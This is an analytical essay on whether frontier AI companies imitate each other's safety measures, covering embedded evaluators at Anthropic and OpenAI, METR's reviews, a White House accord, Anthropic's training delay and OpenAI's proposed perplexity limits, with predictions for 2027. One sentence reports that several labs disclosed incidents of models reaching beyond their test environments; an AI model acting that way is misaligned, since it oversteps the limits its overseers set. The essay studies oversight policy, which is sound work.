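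In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to speak to staff. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

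Both companies let evaluators explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. The right makes decoupling harder to hide, because readers can at least find out that something is missing.

METR has already used this right at Anthropic. It disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted and quoted the company's reason, which was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival that wanted proof of Anthropic's restraint would probably want to see some of that information. Competition therefore limits how far evaluators can reassure one company about another, even when the evaluators have seen everything.

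The evaluators could still disagree publicly with their host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway, but a change in its position so soon after a critical finding is better evidence of a working practice than a pledge would be.

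### Where the other developers stood

Some developers gave outside evaluators access before anyone had promised to. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month-long pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google and Meta therefore already had some experience of working with an outside evaluator by September.

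By early December, the evidence about the other developers consisted mostly of statements and signatures. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed the accord. Microsoft had made a statement, in Nadella's post, but was not among the six signers. No Chinese company signed, and Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mood in China. It is not established whether any of these companies had also let in embedded evaluators by then. Some may have been negotiating in private, as OpenAI presumably was for much of the autumn.

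The confirmed count is therefore two of the twelve frontier developers, though the true number may be higher. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise in two and a half hours but took more than two months to sign agreements that only partly fulfilled it.

### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

All the American companies were under pressure before Amodei published. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI, and ABC News reported that the executives' agreement came after the resignation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The midterm elections were 51 days away. Legislators were urging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems.

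OpenAI was also changing course before Amodei's essay appeared. In an interview on Friday 11 September, the day before the essay, Altman said the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. This is the best evidence for a common cause, and it suggests that OpenAI would have made some announcement about safety that month even without Anthropic's example.

OpenAI could have announced many things, but Altman chose the same measure as Amodei, promised the same "employee-like access" and named Amodei in doing so. An incident or an election explains why a company would want to act, but explains much less well why it would adopt a rival's proposal, in the rival's words, within hours. OpenAI already knew the idea from its work with METR, and the two companies may have talked before either announcement, which the timing of the announcements wouldn't show. Even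 so, direct influence is the most natural explanation for the content of Altman's promise.

The White House accord came 17 days after the September promises, so it can't explain them. It also came a week after OpenAI published its principles for assessors, so OpenAI was already preparing for outside scrutiny. The accord is a more plausible rival explanation for what happened next. Anthropic cited both its own promise and the accord when it admitted METR, while OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's promise. OpenAI's terms were also closer to the accord's loose requirement for an outside evaluator than to "employee-like access".

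If that reading is right, the accord may have weakened the influence of Anthropic's example. It brought more companies into the practice but gave them an easier version to adopt. A company that can cite a presidential accord has less need to match its strictest rival, just as thin model cards reduce the reward for publishing a thorough one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He is describing competition for staff, and the need for several candidates resembles reinforcement. His account is a recollection, though, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has a stake in it. Recruitment is also too slow to explain a reply within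 hours. Competition for staff could matter more for the depth of access. The three employees OpenAI fired said afterwards that they were worried about the company retreating from embedded evaluators, so at least some staff cared how it kept the promise.

Anthropic's position may also make it a poor guide to other companies' thresholds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leading company can slow down at less risk than one that is behind, and it gains more from rules that keep every company in its current position. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements would look like an attempt at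 regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they bind.

The summer's events probably lowered several companies' thresholds for acting, and Anthropic's essay then gave OpenAI something specific to copy, so one adopter was enough to prompt the next. This is contagion between two companies, but it isn't evidence of a critical mass, which would require a third and a fourth developer to admit evaluators because the first two had.

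### A delay and an offer of shared limits

A developer gives up more by delaying a model than by admitting evaluators. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

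The delay was unconditional, which implies a threshold of zero for a pause of this length. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company willing to take so small a step alone may still need every rival's agreement before taking one large enough to matter.

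On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. This proposal is closer to the homeowners' agreement to pay only if everyone pays. OpenAI would not have to do anything until the others join, so it gives up little by making the proposal, but if they did join, the agreement could restrain the whole group far more than one company's six-week delay.

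Anthropic replied within days. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. OpenAI had released its figures in November, and Anthropic followed its example in less than three weeks. Publishing such figures is about the easiest safety practice to adopt, and it will be much harder for companies to agree on limits based on them.

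No matching delay by a rival was apparent by 5 December, though five days is too short to conclude much from that. OpenAI may have stopped some work earlier. Its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, has a section headed "Resuming frontier training with stronger defenses", which implies that training had been interrupted. The heading doesn't establish why or for how long, but the interruption came before Anthropic's delay and so can't have been a response to it.

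Even an agreement among all the American companies would allow only a limited slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If American companies hold to that view, their willingness to pause for longer depends on Chinese developers, which have not signed any agreement.

### Predictions for 2027

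The models make different predictions for the coming year. The predictions in the table are judgements about what each model implies, since none was built for this case.

| Explanation | Prediction for 2027 | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Two hosts are enough to persuade others | At least one more frontier developer admits embedded evaluators without a new law, incident or government agreement | Anthropic and OpenAI host evaluators all year and no other developer joins them |
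| A common cause drives adoption | New hosts appear in clusters, soon after a law, an incident or a summit | New hosts appear one by one in quiet months, including companies that no such event affected |
| Slowing down is a prisoner's dilemma | No close rival delays a major training run unless something binds the others too | A close rival delays for a month or more by choice, with no incident of its own |
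| Slowing down is a coordination game | Once most leading developers accept limits that they can check, the rest join and nobody leaves | A developer breaks the limits while it can see that all the others are keeping them |

The prediction about two hosts is deliberately narrow, and it would help if anyone who thinks the threshold is three or four said so now. Announcement dates could also be misleading, because an agreement announced in February 2027 may stem from the White House meeting in September 2026.

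Laws like the one in Illinois will make it harder to test for critical mass, and more such laws may follow. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators. Clearer evidence will come from companies that these laws don't cover, or from those that give evaluators much more access than the laws require.

OpenAI will be the first test of whether a narrow start leads to fuller adoption. It and Transluce have agreed to aim for a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. If OpenAI then lets evaluators read internal messages and speak freely to staff, the pilot will have led to fuller adoption. If the second assessment is as restricted as the first, or never takes place, Korbak's reading will look right.
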